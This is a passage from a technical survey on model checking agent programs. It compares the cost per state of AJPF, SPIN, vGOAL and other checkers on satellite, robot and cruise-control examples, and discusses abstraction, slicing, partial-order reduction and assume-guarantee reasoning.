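| Program | Seconds per state |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and air traffic control | 0.05 to 0.07 |
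| Satellite, alone or as a follower | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Formation leader | 0.42 to 1.18 |

The machines used for checking differed, but the satellite and leader programs were checked on the same laptop. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the work the agent does between one state and the next. New states were generated much more slowly when the agent's code needed a lot of Prolog-style reasoning, in which the interpreter derives a belief from rules by searching for facts that satisfy them.

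Under the published rules, the leader believes that a formation is complete if every position in it has a satellite that has been assigned there and has reported in. To evaluate this, the interpreter has to go through the positions and look for a suitable satellite for each one. The satellite's listing has a single rule, under which a thruster is repairable if it is using its first fuel line. The aircraft's code has no such rules.

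The requirement also adds work, because AJPF has to track every elementary proposition in it. In the two-stage paper, Dennis and colleagues checked a similar leader program against a series of requirements, each with one more assumption than the last. The simplest contained one proposition and took 11 minutes 20 seconds. The fifth contained nine and took 22 minutes 14 seconds with the same program and environment. On the sixth, AJPF ran out of stack space while building the property automaton. The researchers concluded that the number of propositions affected the running time more than the temporal structure of the formula did.

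This probably explains why, for the leader's line formation, checking 1,381 states took 18 minutes but checking 1,563 states took only 11. The requirement with fewer states mentions nine propositions, including the belief that the formation is complete. The other requirement, about assigning one satellite to two positions, mentions only three, all simple facts about assignments.

The state counts are also not directly comparable between runs, because each counted state is a pair of a program state and an automaton state. A requirement with many assumptions can produce many more pairs without making JPF generate more program states. That may be why the satellite run on thruster x, which had four assumptions, had the lowest time per state in the satellite study.

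Memory was a smaller problem than time in these AJPF runs. While the leader's checking time doubled over the five requirements, its memory use stayed between 408 and 413 MB. The largest aircraft program needed less than half a gigabyte.

### How far this is from a complete check

The largest satellite experiment left out 14 of the 19 inputs counted in the previous section. If adding each one doubled the number of states and the time per state stayed at 0.28 seconds, a search with all 19 inputs would cover roughly 270 million states and take nearly two and a half years on the same laptop.

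The estimate depends heavily on which combinations are possible. Without contradictory reports about positions and plans, only the 648 combinations from the previous section remain, about twenty times as many as in the experiment. If states and time grew in proportion, the check would take roughly 27 hours. A check that long is inconvenient, but a team could run it before each major release. Neither figure is a prediction, because state matching could lower both and the extra beliefs could make each state slower to generate.

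Programs in industrial use can be considerably larger than the satellite program. The Daimler workflow application that Winikoff and Cranefield analysed has 57 goals, about six times as many as the nine named in the printed satellite code. The aircraft pair has one. However, the number of goals gives no reliable estimate of how long a check would take, because the satellite program went from 33 states to 16,609 without gaining a goal.

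## What each state costs, and what other checkers changed

The time a check takes is the number of states multiplied by the average time per state. The program, its environment and the requirement largely determine the number of states, while the time per state depends mainly on the tool. AJPF takes a long time per state. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2011 that their programs had few states by the standards of model checking but still took considerable time to verify. Several other tools generate or check states faster, and their results suggest how much larger a program can get when only the tool improves.

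### Why AJPF is slow

Several layers of software lie between a Gwendolen plan and the processor. An interpreter written in Java executes the plan. A compiler turns that interpreter into bytecode, the instructions that a Java virtual machine executes. Under AJPF, JPF's virtual machine executes the bytecode, and since JPF is itself a Java program, it runs on an ordinary Java virtual machine. Each bytecode instruction in the interpreter therefore takes many processor instructions to execute.

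The interpreter also does a lot of work in each step. It compares the current event with the plans, tests the plans' guards against the agent's beliefs, and fills in variables by unification, which finds values that make two expressions match. It then evaluates every proposition in the requirement. Dennis and colleagues attribute the long checking times to this work, because JPF's virtual machine processes many bytecode instructions for every transition in the state graph.

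SPIN avoids most of these layers. It turns the model and the requirement into a C program, which a compiler translates into machine code before the search begins.

JPF can skip part of the work by handing selected methods to the ordinary virtual machine, provided that they don't hold data that JPF must restore when it backtracks. Dennis and colleagues tried this for unification, but their first attempts were inconclusive.

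### The same robots in three checkers

The best-documented comparison uses two robots that clear rubbish from a 5 × 5 grid. The first robot searches the squares, picks up each piece and carries it to the second robot, which burns it. The first robot's arm can fail up to twice per piece, and the rubbish can lie anywhere on the grid.

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues wrote both robots in AgentSpeak(F) and translated them automatically into Promela for SPIN and into Java for JPF. Dennis and colleagues later rewrote the same program in Gwendolen to measure the overhead of AJPF's support for many languages. All three runs checked that the first robot eventually intends to continue its search while believing it is checking squares.

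| Checker | States | Time | Average time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65.78 s | 0.0002 s |
| JPF, Java translation | 236,946 | 18 h 49 min 16 s | 0.29 s |
| AJPF, Gwendolen | 23,655 | 9 h | 1.4 s |

AJPF explored one-fourteenth as many states as SPIN and took about 500 times as long. That is about 7,000 times as long per state, but total time is the better measure because AJPF's states lie further apart. The Promela version divides each reasoning cycle into four steps that SPIN can interleave with the other robot's steps, whereas one transition in JPF can cover much more of the agent's reasoning.

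Dennis and colleagues caution that the drop from almost 19 hours to nine between the two JPF experiments may not be due to AJPF's design at all, because JPF itself had changed continuously and become much faster in the meantime. They conclude only that a framework for many languages is unlikely to be less efficient than a translation made for one. They describe SPIN as "vastly superior" in efficiency.

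The gap between tools also depends on the program. When Bordini and colleagues fixed the rubbish at two known squares, SPIN took 5.25 seconds and JPF took 76.63, about 15 times as long. With random placement, JPF took about 1,000 times as long as SPIN. Two pieces can lie on different squares in 300 ways, and the extra cases raised JPF's time almost 900-fold but SPIN's only 12-fold. Bordini and colleagues conceded that JPF appeared to scale less well, but they had used an old version. They expected a version of JPF specialised for AgentSpeak to be at least ten times as fast.

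### What the translation to SPIN required

SPIN was fast, but it restricted the agent program. Promela has no strings, so the translator replaces every name with a number. Promela also needs a fixed size for every data structure, so the programmer has to set nine limits in advance, including the maximum number of beliefs, pending events and unread messages. If a run exceeds one of the limits on the agent's data, an assertion fails and the verification stops.

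AgentSpeak(F) also rules out nested terms, so a belief can contain constants and variables but no expression built from other expressions. A goal cannot return a value through an unfilled variable, but the agent can store the value as a belief and look it up later. Handling failed plans was left for future work, and the user has to write the environment in Promela. The Java translation removed most of the size limits and was much simpler to build, but it was the version that took almost 19 hours.

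SPIN checks the Promela translation, so its result applies to the running agent only if the translation behaves the same way. The translation keeps enough of the reasoning cycle to expose mistakes in an agent's beliefs. Bordini and colleagues expected that whenever the first robot believes there is rubbish on its square, there will eventually be rubbish at the second robot's square. Both checkers rejected this requirement. The second robot can burn the last piece while the first is still on that square, and the first robot believes the rubbish is still there until it updates its beliefs. The other five requirements held.

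### Generating the graph once

In the two-stage paper, Dennis and colleagues tried using AJPF to execute the agent program and record the state graph, and SPIN to check the graph. Another group had already used JPF in this way for Brahms, a different agent language. The export is simple because the graph is already a list of numbered states with labels. Each state becomes a labelled line in Promela that sets the propositions to true or false, followed by a jump to each possible next state.

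The researchers tested this on the satellite leader and the series of six requirements from the previous section:

| Requirement | Propositions | AJPF alone | AJPF building the graph | SPIN | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 2 | 3 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 3 | 5 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
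| 4 | 7 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 5 | 9 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | 10 | stack overflow | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

The SPIN times include translating the requirement into an automaton and compiling the C program. They never exceed 2% of the total, so even an instantaneous checker would barely have shortened any run. Nearly all the time goes into executing the agent program, which still happens in JPF.

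The time saved comes from reusing one graph for several requirements. AJPF could build the graph for the sixth requirement, which tracks all ten propositions, and SPIN could then check all six requirements on it. If the SPIN times stayed the same, the whole series would take about 23 minutes. AJPF alone needed over 80 minutes for the first five. However, the user has to know the propositions in advance, because the graph contains only the labels, not the agent's beliefs and goals. If a later requirement mentions a new belief, the user has to run AJPF again.

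The translator that the researchers used with SPIN easily built an automaton for the sixth requirement's formula, so AJPF's failure on that requirement was a defect of the tool. The researchers consider this a compelling reason to have a second checker available.

An exported graph has to include every path, so AJPF can't use the shortcuts that saved it about a third of the time on the largest aircraft program. Certification may also become more expensive, since an authority could require evidence for AJPF, SPIN and the combination of the two. But Dennis and colleagues have more confidence in SPIN's temporal-logic code than in their own, which has been tested and developed far less.

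When AJPF exports a model to PRISM, it also records the probability of each transition. PRISM took 1.3 seconds on each of the five aircraft models, which ranged from 16 to 408 states, because its fixed start-up work took longer than the checking. The benefit of the export here was that PRISM can check a kind of requirement that AJPF cannot, such as one on the probability that the aircraft evades.

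### Running GOAL's own interpreter

AJPF checks GOAL programs on its own interpreter, which may not behave exactly like the standard one. Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk (2010), in *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, avoided this problem by having their checker call the standard interpreter to produce each new state. The verdict therefore applies directly to an agent that runs on that interpreter. The checker keeps track of the states it has visited and compares them with an automaton for the requirement as it goes. Like AJPF, it executes the program, but it doesn't use JPF's virtual machine.

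The evidence for the interpreter-based checker's speed is thin. *Model Checking of vGOAL* reports that the researchers compared their checker with AJPF and with one built on Maude, a general-purpose tool for executing formal rules. Theirs was the fastest, but the test was a blocks world, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, with one agent and no random outcomes. Dennis and colleagues cite the same work to show that AJPF's performance is comparable to that of the Maude system. Each group has picked the result that suits its own tool, and a puzzle with one deterministic agent is weak evidence of how either tool would perform on a satellite with faulty thrusters.

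*Model Checking of vGOAL* also criticises the interpreter-based checker for having no techniques to reduce the state space. That was true in 2010, but Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, added two for GOAL, slicing and partial-order reduction. They report savings similar to those in conventional model checking.

### vGOAL and the warehouse robots

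vGOAL is a language for specifying safe decisions, which Yi Yang and Tom Holvoet based on GOAL. Their translator turns a vGOAL specification into a state graph for either of two standard checkers, NuSMV or Storm. NuSMV is a symbolic checker, which means that it represents whole sets of states by formulas, and Storm calculates probabilities.

Yang and Holvoet's test case is a real logistics system with three mobile robots. The robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station, and a fourth agent grants permission to enter each location so that the robots don't collide. Every action can fail, and a failed movement can disable a robot. They checked that at least one run finishes all deliveries without an error, and that battery levels and locations are safe in every state. They used a 2020 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory.

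| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the graph | NuSMV | Generation time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s | 0.05 s |
| 2, 2, 1 | 10,598 | 26 min | 59 s | 0.15 s |
| 2, 2, 2 | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s | 0.28 s |
| 3, 3, 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min | 0.55 s |

The last of these graphs has more states than any in the AJPF studies, but producing each state was not much faster. AJPF took between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds per state for the satellite program, on a laptop about eight years older. The tools count states differently, so this comparison doesn't prove that vGOAL's translator is slow. Graph generation took about 94% of the time in the largest case, so a fast checker at the end of the process leaves the same bottleneck as in the two-stage experiment.

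The time per state also rose with the size of the graph. Between the first and last rows, the number of states grew 25-fold, but the generation time grew 277-fold and NuSMV's time grew more than 800-fold. A symbolic checker works best when its input has a regular structure that a short formula can capture. An exported graph lists its states individually, so there may be little for NuSMV to compress. Dennis and colleagues raised the same concern about their own exports.

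Yang and Holvoet therefore offer a quicker search for errors. They check each robot alone with its full list of three deliveries, and then all three robots together with one delivery each, in all eight combinations of the two pick-up stations. These 11 checks covered about 24,000 states and took 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for three robots with three deliveries each. An error in any of the checks proves that the full specification is faulty. Even if no errors turn up, the full specification may still contain one, because the checks never cover three robots working through their full lists together.

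vGOAL restricts the programmer less than AgentSpeak(F) does. Rules are written in first-order logic over variables with declared domains, and each agent works through its goals in order. The translator computes each agent's next decision with the same procedure as the vGOAL interpreter, which also makes the decisions in the real system. Yang and Holvoet prove that the resulting graph is equivalent to the specification. Their method is therefore close to checking the deployed program, although the proof covers only the algorithm, and the translator's code could still contain a bug.

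Their assessment of other tools warrants more caution, because they are presenting a rival tool. They call the AgentSpeak(F) method inefficient, yet they use its 65 seconds in SPIN to show that AJPF's nine hours is slow. They also write that the two-stage experiments show that PRISM is much more efficient than AJPF and SPIN, but according to the two-stage paper, its PRISM and JPF results cannot be compared. They contrast PRISM's 1.3 seconds with about 0.14 seconds for Storm, but most of those 1.3 seconds was start-up time, so we can learn almost nothing about larger models from the difference. Running the same agents in vGOAL and in AJPF would settle the matter, but in 2024 that comparison was still only planned.

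### BDI programs as bigraphs

Archibald, Calder and colleagues at the University of Glasgow have put more effort into covering a full BDI language than into speed. In *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, they object that existing methods either simplify the language, as the translation to Promela does, or check one implementation of it. They encode the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), which contains everything in AgentSpeak and adds concurrency, recovery from failed plans, and goals that describe a condition to achieve.

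A bigraph is a diagram that records both which nodes lie inside others and which nodes are linked, regardless of where they lie. A bigraph encoding of an agent represents its beliefs, plans and intentions as parts of the diagram, and rules that rewrite the diagram reproduce the execution steps of the agent language. The checker then explores every diagram the rules can produce. Because it checks a model of the agent, its result doesn't cover faults in the software that runs the program.

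Later work extends what these models can describe. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues point out that most methods examine an agent in only some of its possible environments, and they add a definition of environments that includes external changes. This criticism applies to the satellite experiments, in which most of the possible percepts never occurred. *Quantitative Modelling and Analysis of BDI Agents*, also by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, adds probabilities for action outcomes and for the agent's selection of plans.

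In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues extend the approach to agents whose choices have no fixed probabilities. They model the agent as a Markov decision process, which has both chance events and free choices, so a tool can search for the choices that make success most likely. AJPF's export to PRISM has no free choices, since every transition carries a probability. All these extensions let researchers check more about an agent program, but they don't reduce the number of states, and each new source of chance or change can add more.

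### How many more inputs a faster checker allows

On the robot benchmark, the faster tool took 65.78 seconds and the slower one nine hours, a factor of about 500. If every yes/no input doubles the number of states and the time per state stays constant, a checker that is F times as fast can handle log₂ F more inputs in the same time, so a 500-fold speed-up allows about nine more. If the program grows instead by adding agents with ten configurations each, the same speed-up allows only two more agents.

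The true factor could easily be half or double 500, because the three robot runs took place years apart on different machines and the SPIN translation simplified the language. An error of that size would change the answer by only one input.

Being able to check nine more inputs can still be useful. The satellite experiment with faults in any thruster allowed five of the satellite's 19 inputs, not counting the reports on fuel lines, and took AJPF 79 minutes. A checker 500 times as fast could handle 14 inputs in the same time. It would take a little under two days to handle all 19, compared with almost two and a half years in AJPF. But a satellite in a team has 31 inputs, which would take even the faster checker about 20 years.

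Memory would also become a problem. SPIN used 210.51 MB to check the robots, or about 630 bytes per state. At that rate, the roughly 270 million states of the satellite with all 19 inputs would need about 170 GB.

These estimates assume that the inputs are independent, and changing that assumption has a larger effect than changing the checker. Ruling out contradictory reports about positions and plans reduces the satellite's combinations by a factor of about 800.

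## Abstraction and what it leaves out

The satellite's contradictory percepts show that the content of the model can matter more than the tool that searches it. An abstraction is a simplified model that omits or merges details of the real system so that the checker has fewer states to visit. This reduction is useful only if we can still learn something about the real system from the result.

### When a result carries over

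An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If every run of the model meets a requirement, every run of the real system meets it too, because the real runs are among the model's runs:

Runs(system) ⊆ Runs(model) ⊆ runs that meet the requirement.

A failure is harder to interpret because the run that breaks the requirement may be one the real system could never produce. Somebody has to read this counterexample to find out whether the failure is spurious.

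Restricting the inputs has the opposite effect. If a model leaves out all thruster faults, the real satellite can do everything the model does, but it can also do things the model cannot. Such a model is an under-approximation. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *Model Checking Rational Agents*, set out what follows in each case:

| Model | The requirement holds in the model | The requirement fails in the model |
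|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | It holds for the real system | The failure may be spurious |
| Under-approximation | It may fail in the cases left out | The real system has the same fault |

These rules apply to requirements on all runs, such as those AJPF checks, but not to the vGOAL requirement that at least one run finishes all deliveries, because the successful run might exist only in the over-approximation.

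In *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009) merge each agent's states and actions into coarser ones. They prove that if a requirement about what the agents know over time holds for the merged system, it also holds for the original.

The satellite models combine over-approximation with restricted inputs. In the model for thruster x, the percepts about x can change in any order, including orders that no real thruster would produce, but thrusters y and z never fail. A proof in this model covers the real satellite only while y and z keep working, and a property that fails in the model might still hold for the real satellite.

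### Requirements about beliefs

Dennis and colleagues take the physical world out of the model by changing the requirement. They prove that the agent never believes that something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". The checker then needs no model of orbits or braking distances. They argue that the crucial property to establish for a decision-making program is that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

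The general formula for safety, □B(¬bad), requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. This is stronger than the formula's description, which requires only that the agent never believes `bad`, or □¬B(bad). An agent with no information about danger, such as one controlling an aircraft with its radar switched off, satisfies the weaker formula but not the stronger one. AJPF can express only the weaker formula directly, because its belief operator applies to a single fact and not to the negation of a fact.

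The usual way to keep the physical world in the model is a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose states also contain equations for continuous quantities such as speed. Checkers for hybrid automata scale badly when the decisions are complicated, so users often replace the decision-making with an arbitrary choice among its possible outcomes. That is also an over-approximation, and it produces spurious failures when the arbitrary choice is one the real decision-maker would have rejected. Dennis and colleagues instead keep the decisions exact and make the physical world arbitrary.

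A proof about beliefs can still lead to a conclusion about the world if one adds assumptions. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with their searching robot on a 3 × 3 grid. Whenever the robot asks for percepts, the environment randomly reports either that it sees a person or that it does not. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then added three assumptions:

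- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

These imply that the robot eventually finds the person. Suppose it never believes it sees them. By the AJPF result, it eventually believes it is in the person's square, and by the second assumption it really is there. By the first assumption, it then believes it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot believes it sees the person, and at that point they are in the same square.

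The Logics Workbench, an automatic theorem prover, found the proof for the 3 × 3 grid. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person could keep missing each other. The main advantage of this approach is that anyone can read the three assumptions and object to them. The first is easy to object to in a collapsed building, where dust or rubble may block the robot's view.

### Sensor readings as random percepts

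The agent still needs input from sensors, which produce numbers. The satellite's abstraction engine turns these numbers into a few discrete beliefs. For example, the control system might record a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent only needs a belief about whether a thruster is broken. The abstraction replaces a vast number of possible pressure values with a belief that is either present or absent.

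All sensor information reaches the agent through this engine, so Dennis and colleagues could leave the engine, the control software and the spacecraft out of the model and let the checker supply combinations of beliefs directly. If the checker supplies every combination the engine could produce, whenever the engine could produce it, the model over-approximates everything outside the agent.

The proofs don't cover mistakes in the engine. If its threshold for a broken thruster is wrong, the agent may never learn of a fault. The satellite then drifts out of position, even though every proof about the agent's response to the belief "thruster x is broken" remains valid. The researchers verified only the reasoning agent and relied on separate tests of the complete system, in simulation and on hardware.

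Random percepts also include combinations that should never occur. The simpler cruise-control agent has four yes/no inputs, which give 16 combinations. In four of these, the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, so a quarter of the combinations are unnecessary if the driver never does this. For the satellite, about 99.9% of the combinations contain contradictory reports about positions or plans.

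The extra combinations also affect how programmers write the agent. In the published cruise-control code, the agent passes on the driver's request to accelerate only if it does not believe the driver is braking. Without this guard, the car could accelerate while the driver brakes, and a requirement forbidding that would fail. The failure would be spurious for a driver who uses one foot for both pedals, but a stuck sensor could report that both pedals are pressed, and then the guard would be useful.

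### Percepts that change only when the agent acts

In the satellite experiments, the environment draws new percepts only after the agent acts. Suppose the agent has five yes/no inputs and goes through four reasoning cycles between two actions. A single draw gives 32 possible inputs, but a draw in every cycle would give 32⁴, or about a million, possible input histories. State matching would merge many of them, but the checker would still have much more work than with a single draw.

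This assumption is restrictive because real sensors can deliver new data while the agent is still reasoning. The published code for the searching robot shows the kind of mistake the assumption can hide. When the robot leaves a square without having seen anyone, it marks the square as empty, updates its belief about its position, and only then moves.

A slow camera might report the person just after the robot has marked the square as empty. The printed plans send the robot only to unmarked squares, so it would search elsewhere and could then conclude that the whole area is empty, leaving the person behind. This sequence never occurs in an environment where percepts change only when the agent acts.

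The sequence would satisfy one of the requirements that Dennis and colleagues proved for the robot, which states that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Here the robot believes that the area is empty, so a more realistic environment would not have exposed the mistake without a better requirement.

### What Dennis and colleagues proved about the thrusters

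The satellite's recovery from a broken thruster is the hardest case for these methods, and the results are easy to overstate. They cover the following:

| Statement about a satellite working alone | Thrusters that can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It eventually believes it is holding its position, under four assumptions | x | Proved |
| The same, with matching assumptions for y and z | x, y and z | Not checked |
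| If a manoeuvre plan arrives, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y and z | Proved |

Two of the proof's four assumptions are that switching the fuel line repairs thruster x and that a fault in x never forces an abort, so the proof does not cover a thruster whose second fuel line also fails. The conclusion is also only about what the agent believes, and the satellite might be somewhere else.

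These results do not show that the agent recovers from a fault in the y or z thruster. If its plans treat all three thrusters alike, renaming x throughout the proof would give the same result for y alone and for z alone, but would not cover two thrusters failing during the same manoeuvre. The weaker statement covers such runs but does not require the agent to recover.

AJPF had already searched the program with faults in all three thrusters, so the obstacle was the property automaton for the longer list of assumptions. A separate translator, like the one in the two-stage experiments, might have solved this problem.

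### Environment models and monitors

A structured environment model avoids impossible percepts by specifying which percepts can occur together and what can cause them. In *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues write the environment as a set of rules. A rule gives the changes that follow an action or, if it has no action, changes that happen by themselves. For example, the rules could let a car reach the speed limit only after the agent has told it to accelerate.

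In *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher deliberately leave the link between actions and their effects out of their environment model, so any percept can appear or disappear at any time. They consider this more realistic because an action takes time to have an effect and may have none. A model that includes this link produces fewer runs, but its proofs depend on the world responding as the model's rules describe.

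A modeller can write an assumption into the Java class for the environment or add it to the requirement as a condition. An assumption in the Java class keeps the search small because it prevents the unwanted percepts from arising. But Dennis and colleagues warn that users of a verification result, and even the modellers, may not notice assumptions in an executable model. A condition in the requirement is easy to see, but it can make the property automaton too large to build, as happened in the thruster case.

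If the assumption fails in operation, the proof no longer applies, wherever the assumption appears. Ferrando and colleagues have proposed using run-time monitors, which are programs that watch the running system and raise an alarm when the assumption fails.

Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. If the model assumes that the satellite never reports two positions at once, a single contradictory report shows that the assumption has failed. No finite observation can refute the assumption that a plan eventually arrives, because the plan might still come. The monitor needs a deadline, such as ten seconds, and AJPF's requirement language cannot express one. To test whether the searching robot's camera is correct, a monitor would need independent information about where the person is.

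An alarm also does not restore the guarantee. The agent needs plans for what to do next, and these plans would need checking as well.

### Removing parts of the program

Property-based slicing shortens the agent program itself by removing whatever cannot affect a particular requirement. Unlike the methods above, it is meant to produce a program that meets the requirement if and only if the original does.

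In their first version, Bordini and colleagues built a graph of the dependencies in the program and its environment. It connects plans to the steps they contain, actions to the percepts they change, and percepts to the plans they trigger. The algorithm keeps each plan whose trigger has a path to something the requirement mentions, such as a belief change or an action, and deletes the rest.

The algorithm was tested on a 25-plan AgentSpeak program for a Mars rover, with SPIN as the checker. The first requirement was that the rover places its measuring arm on a rock only if it believes it is in the correct position. The algorithm could remove the plans for sending data to Earth, because they run only after the measurement. For the second requirement, that the rover eventually transmits all the data it intends to send, the algorithm removed only one plan, which reacts to ordinary rocks as new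 targets.

Winikoff and colleagues later adapted slicing to Gwendolen programs and AJPF. Their method takes account of the order of steps and of failed plans, and can remove individual steps from a plan that has to stay. The measured savings were as follows:

| Program and checker | Plans | Checking time | Other savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, arm position, SPIN | transmission plans removed | about 26% less | 33% less memory |
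| Mars rover, data transmission, SPIN | 25 to 24 | about 26% less | 21% less memory |
| Cruise control, AJPF | 9 to 6 | 12.4 s to 5.3 s | – |
| Satellite, AJPF | 35 to 24 | about 38 min to 27 min | 117,554 states to 67,670 |

Removing one plan from the rover program cut checking time by a quarter. That plan could start a second intention while the rover was transmitting, so the checker had to combine every stage of transmitting with every stage of approaching a rock. SPIN's own slicing tool saved nothing on this program. Bordini and colleagues explain that general slicing tools cannot detect savings that depend on what beliefs, desires and intentions mean in an agent program.

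Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009) showed in *Property-based slicing for agent verification* that their slice is stuttering-equivalent to the original program, meaning that both go through the same sequences of relevant facts if immediate repetitions are ignored. The requirement language has no "next step" operator, so none of its formulas can distinguish the two programs. According to Winikoff and colleagues, slicing cut the checking time for one requirement in the 2009 study by 61%, but the researchers had sliced the program entirely by hand.

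A requirement may concern only a small part of a program. In the cruise-control example, the requirement was that the car accelerates only if the agent believes it is safe to do so. Winikoff and colleagues used slicing to remove three plans, including the only two that brake the car. If the slicing is correct, the requirement holds for the sliced program exactly when it holds for the original, even though the sliced program can never brake.

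The older method kept only three of the nine plans and was marginally faster, at 5.1 seconds, but Winikoff and colleagues found that it removed plans the program needs. A Gwendolen agent that has a goal but no applicable plan gets stuck in a loop and stops checking its sensors. Even a plan that does nothing can be essential because it prevents this. Winikoff and colleagues explain why their own method should be correct but leave the formal proof to future work, so the method might still remove a plan that contains a fault.

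On the satellite program, both methods reduced 35 plans to 24. With the older method, this reduction did not change the checking time. The newer method saved time because it also removed steps from the remaining plans.

This experiment used the weaker statement about faults in any thruster. The original study checked what appears to be the same statement with 16,609 states in 79 minutes. The unsliced program in the later study had about seven times as many states but took half as long to check. The two studies must have differed in how they counted states or in what they modelled, so the only informative comparison is between the later study's results before and after slicing.

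Slicing reduced the satellite's states by a factor of 1.7. If each yes/no input doubles the number of states, this reduction is too small to offset one more input. The 61% saving in the 2009 study would allow one more input in the same time. These savings help a team that runs the same check every day, but they hardly change the size of program the team can verify.

AJPF still had no slicer at the time of this work. Winikoff and colleagues wrote a separate Prolog program to build the graph and mark the parts to keep. They prepared the agent program beforehand and removed the unneeded parts afterwards, both by hand.

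### Following one order instead of all of them

Partial-order reduction leaves the agent program unchanged and skips redundant orderings during the search. As Penczek explains, if the order of independent steps does not affect whether a requirement holds, the checker needs to follow only one order. In practice, it usually follows a few.

In the best case, following a single order of the agents' steps removes the exponential growth. Two independent agents with ten steps each have 121 joint states, even after state matching. A checker that follows a single order visits only 21 of them, the starting state and one after each step. With three such agents, it visits 31 states instead of 1,331. Skipping the other states is safe as long as they don't affect whether the requirement holds.

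Real agents are rarely so independent. They send each other messages and act on a shared environment, and two steps can swap places only if neither affects the other. Even inside one agent, a new belief can make the guard of an unrelated plan true. When Jongmans and colleagues added slicing and partial-order reduction to their GOAL checker, they could not apply existing methods directly because an agent's states differ too much from a conventional program's. They redefined the underlying notions for agents so that both methods use the same relations, which lets a tool that applies both reuse code and save computing time.

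AJPF can use the partial-order reduction built into JPF, so the published state counts may already reflect some of that reduction. Partial-order reduction does little for a satellite working alone, where most of the states come from different percepts. The checker has to explore both a run in which a thruster breaks and one in which it keeps working, because neither is a reordering of the other.

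## Checking one agent at a time and combining the results

Slicing and partial-order reduction make the search smaller, but the checker still has to search the whole system at once. Compositional verification checks each agent separately, with an environment model in place of the other agents, and then combines the results by logical deduction. If this works, the sizes of the separate searches add up instead of multiplying.

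### The rule, and the two rescue robots

The usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a system has two parts, M₁ and M₂, and should meet a requirement g. The researcher looks for a statement a about M₂'s behaviour and proves two things:

- M₁ meets g in any surroundings that satisfy a.
- M₂ satisfies a, whatever M₁ does.

It follows that M₁ and M₂ together meet g.

Dennis and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for the two rescue robots, the searcher s and the lifter l. They wanted to show that whenever the searcher finds a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

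| Statement | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| If the searcher finds a person, it sends a message | □(B(s, found) → ◇B(s, sent)) | AJPF, searcher alone |
| Messages arrive | □(B(s, sent) → ◇B(l, received)) | assumption |
| If the lifter receives a message, it frees the person | □(B(l, received) → ◇B(l, free)) | AJPF, lifter alone |
| A find leads to a rescue | □(B(s, found) → ◇B(l, free)) | deduction |

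If the searcher believes at some moment that it has found a person, then at that moment or later it believes it has sent the message. The lifter then eventually receives the message, and from that point it eventually believes the person is free. The Logics Workbench proved this deduction automatically.

The researchers could also have checked both robots together, with message delivery as an assumption in the requirement. Checking each robot separately saves work because AJPF searches the states of only one robot at a time. The property automaton is also smaller, since neither requirement contains the delivery assumption.

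The printed formula for the searcher requires a message with some coordinates, but not necessarily the right ones. In the Logics Workbench input, each belief is a single symbol, so the coordinates disappear. Dennis and colleagues say they simplified the printed formulas, so the formula they checked may have been stricter.

A more realistic lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. AJPF cannot prove that this lifter ever believes the person is free, because the report may never come. It can only prove that the lifter eventually intends to free the person or believes it has done so. Dennis and colleagues restored the original conclusion by assuming that whenever the lifter intends to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. This is a large assumption because it implies that the robot can lift whatever has fallen on the person.

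### What the split saves for the satellites

The satellite team shows how large the saving could be. If every combination of the leader's 1,563 states for the line formation and the 472 states of each of four followers could occur, a joint search would have

1,563 × 472⁴ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ states.

This number is a calculated upper bound, and the real one would be far lower because the followers often wait for orders. But at the follower's speed of about 0.4 seconds per state, AJPF would take a million years to check the full product and about a year to check one-millionth of it, while the separate checks took minutes.

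The two sets of results can nearly be combined. The leader's proof assumes that each follower reports back, and the follower's proof shows that it does if its manoeuvre plans arrive and work. Combining them also requires assuming that messages arrive in both directions and repeating the follower's check for the other positions in the formation, since the published check covers only the middle one. Dennis and colleagues wrote out the full deduction for the rescue robots but not for the satellites.

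### Decisions in one tool and timing in another

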